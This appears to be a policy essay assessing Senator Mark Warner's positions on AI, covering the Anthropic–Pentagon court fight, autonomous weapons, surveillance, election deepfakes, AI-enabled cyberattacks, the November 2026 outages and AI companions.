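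The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws define a risk differently. The Washington court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas saw a contract dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington for much the same reason Warner had worried about the precedent. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's reading is broad. Under it, a supplier that openly states limits on the use of its software, as most do, and sticks to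 them could count as a manipulator.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still pending in November, and the second designation remained in force.

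Warner's appeal to the rest of the industry had some support. Clearinghouse lists briefs backing Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Most of them filed before the podcast came out.

### Weapons that fire without approval

Warner was more willing to accept weapons without a human in the loop for defending an aircraft carrier than for offensive use. He could not imagine Congress deciding the country was ready for such weapons, but he wanted lawmakers to debate the question rather than leave the decision to Hegseth.

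The distinction makes practical sense. A carrier's crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, which has nobody on board. An attacker can usually wait, and has to tell soldiers from civilians, which is much harder than recognising a missile. If the attacker makes a mistake, people who posed no threat may die.

But defensive systems make fatal mistakes too. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The line between defense and offense is also hard to write into law, since a drone that guards a base by destroying enemy launchers is arguably doing both. A rule based on the target and the time available would be easier to apply. It could allow automatic fire at missiles when there is no time to ask a person, but require human approval for any strike likely to kill people.

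Anthropic's objection was narrower than Warner's. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, so his objection would no longer apply if later models could. The Pentagon answered both men that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add further limits. That answer is reasonable if the law is adequate, but Warner thinks it isn't. His letters accused the administration of sidelining military lawyers during its lethal operations in Latin America, so he had little confidence in its view of what was lawful.

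### The school in Minab

Warner wanted a full investigation of the bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab before anyone drew conclusions. He noted that the school was next to an Iranian military base, and asked whether the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had made the error. He was impatient with Trump's suggestion that Iran had bombed its own school.

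Kantrowitz had asked whether Palantir's technology was involved, and Warner did not say. Anthropic could not have said whether Claude was involved, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model. The Pentagon, and perhaps the contractors that run its systems, would have to establish what part software played.

A human in the loop would not necessarily prevent a strike like this one. Someone who approves a target is unlikely to notice that the intelligence about it is wrong or out of date if they see only the same information as the software. Warner's safeguard would therefore also need a rule about how recently someone must have checked the target.

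His call to wait was fair in March, when the war was less than a month old. But the longer an investigation takes, the more waiting helps the Pentagon, which can avoid blame as long as it publishes nothing.

### Whether the Pentagon is watching Americans

Warner said he did not know whether the Pentagon was building an AI system to monitor Americans because the administration had not been forthcoming. He did not expect answers unless Republicans joined in asking.

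Federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep Warner's committee "fully and currently informed", and he was its senior Democrat. If he did not know whether such a system existed, few people outside the administration could have known, though his not knowing is not evidence that it does exist. A programme elsewhere in the Pentagon might come under the armed services committees instead, and Warner thought they should be asking too.

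Anthropic might not know either, because it cannot read the Pentagon's requests to Claude. It could therefore forbid mass surveillance without being able to detect it. Warner's letters suggested a possible solution by asking whether engineers with security clearance, working inside the Pentagon, had any means of alerting company bosses who lacked clearance. Such a channel would be useful, but it would put a lot of responsibility on a few engineers who could go to prison for disclosing too much.

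The Pentagon insisted that it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, but a great deal of surveillance may be lawful. Government agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from brokers without a warrant. An AI model might be able to read enough of it to follow millions of people, which an analyst could never do. Anthropic made this point about laws that predate the technology.

Warner worried about the Department of Homeland Security. He told Kantrowitz about a woman who was refused Global Entry, which speeds up border checks, because officials had evidence that she had attended a protest. Palantir and other contractors had told him they were not helping to target protesters, but he had no independent way to check.

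The judges in the court cases considered whether the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance, but they did not consider Warner's question of whether the Pentagon was carrying any out. Warner will be better placed to find out from January 2027, when he is due to become chairman and will be able to call hearings himself.

### AI in the midterm elections

Warner's main fear about the 2026 election was foreign disruption, perhaps through a convincing deepfake released at a critical moment. Trump's talk of a federal takeover also worried him.

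One safeguard would be to require labels on political ads made with AI. Labels matter much more when an ad invents a candidate's words than when it shows an artificial sunset. Campaigns can fairly argue that labeling every edited image would teach viewers to ignore the labels. A rule covering only realistic depictions of real people would avoid this and still cover the kind of fake that worries Warner. His 2017 bill would have made online advertisers disclose who paid for their ads, but that would not tell viewers whether a candidate had really said the words.

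Neither a deepfake nor federal interference stopped the opposition, Warner's own party, from winning control of both chambers in the 2026 midterms. That is good evidence against his worst case, which would have been hard to miss, but it doesn't show that foreign governments stayed out. An executive order Trump signed in 2018 gave intelligence agencies 45 days after a federal election to assess foreign interference. On that timetable, an assessment of the midterms would be ready in mid-December.

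### Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks

Warner said little about cyberattacks in the podcast. Two weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic held back its general release and gave some organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. On 16 April Warner told Semafor's conference that Mythos could "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems", and called this a "holy heck" moment.

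He was probably exaggerating. Finding a flaw in a program is different from breaking into a guarded network and staying there unnoticed. But he was right that a model which finds flaws quickly could help attackers as well as defenders. The government saw the benefits too. By the time he spoke, or soon afterwards, the NSA and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, even though the Pentagon had called its maker a national security risk.

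In June, Warner wrote to the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, that America's critical infrastructure was "in grave danger" from criminals and foreign adversaries with AI tools. In the letter, Warner (2026) asked Mullin to restore the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect systems such as power grids. The Trump administration had removed nearly a third of the agency's staff since January 2025, according to Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). He also introduced a bill requiring the agency to update its plans for defending each industry. These proposals are modest, but they would help against any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

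Later evidence supports his concern. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and hackers aligned with foreign states had been using an AI tool called ARTEX since August to automate attacks (Gatz, 2026, *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*). The tool is meant to test a network's defences by trying to break in. Some attackers gained high-level access to a system in under three hours.

### The November outages

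The FBI's warning came in the middle of a run of failures that looked to many people like an attack. Gatz gives the explanations available at the time:

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Apple's iCloud email, photos and sign-in | None given |
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A months-old bug, exposed by routine network changes |
| 13 November | Air traffic control network, which stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours | A flood of data, possibly from a new router |
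| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's customer accounts | A software bug |
| 17 November (reported) | The NSA's internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

In a statement on 17 November, Warner said there was no sign of a cyberattack, foreign interference or a coordinated effort, and that the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". He argued that AI was finding flaws in so many systems at once that companies and agencies had to install fixes faster than their networks could handle. He called this a preliminary view and wanted a full investigation.

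The administration agreed that there had been no attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said so on television, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "zero evidence" that the failures were related. Warner deserves credit for this part of his statement, because he had spent the year warning about AI-enabled attacks and could easily have hinted that the failures were one.

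His explanation is much less well supported. The NSA's scheduled maintenance may have included repairs of the kind he described, but the agency did not attribute the outage to AI in its statement. Microsoft said its failure had nothing to do with AI or cybersecurity. The new router was part of a project to replace copper cable with fibre, not an urgent repair, and the Federal Aviation Administration was also investigating a radar site in Texas. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) points out that Warner named no affected systems and gave no technical findings in his statement.

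None of the explanations in the table includes hurried security repairs, and at least two indicate other causes. Large organisations also had serious failures long before AI could find software flaws. Warner may still be right about the pressure on the people who maintain these systems, and the final reports could show that this pressure contributed to some of the failures.

Walsh (2026) reports in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* that Warner wants a law requiring companies to disclose vulnerabilities involving AI. Attackers can read a public notice as easily as defenders can, so companies would have to rush to repair the flaw before attackers exploit it. If Warner is right about the outages, this would add to the pressure he blames for them. It would be safer to warn the affected companies privately and give them time to test a repair before anyone publishes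 the flaw. His July bill on early access to frontier models comes closer to this.

### AI companions

Warner found chatbot romances unsettling and told Kantrowitz that a society "needs to procreate". He thought the case for legislation was clearest for children, and suggested only a bigger warning for adults. Kantrowitz agreed about children but thought adults should be free to choose.

He said such relationships had become common enough to show up in statistics, but he cited none. Even good statistics would be hard to interpret. If people with AI companions turned out to be lonelier than others, it might be because people who are already lonely are more likely to turn to a chatbot.

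A warning lets adults decide for themselves, but it depends on the reader being able to weigh the risk, which a nine-year-old can't be expected to do. Age checks, which the White House also supports, and limits on how chatbots may talk to children would protect young users better.
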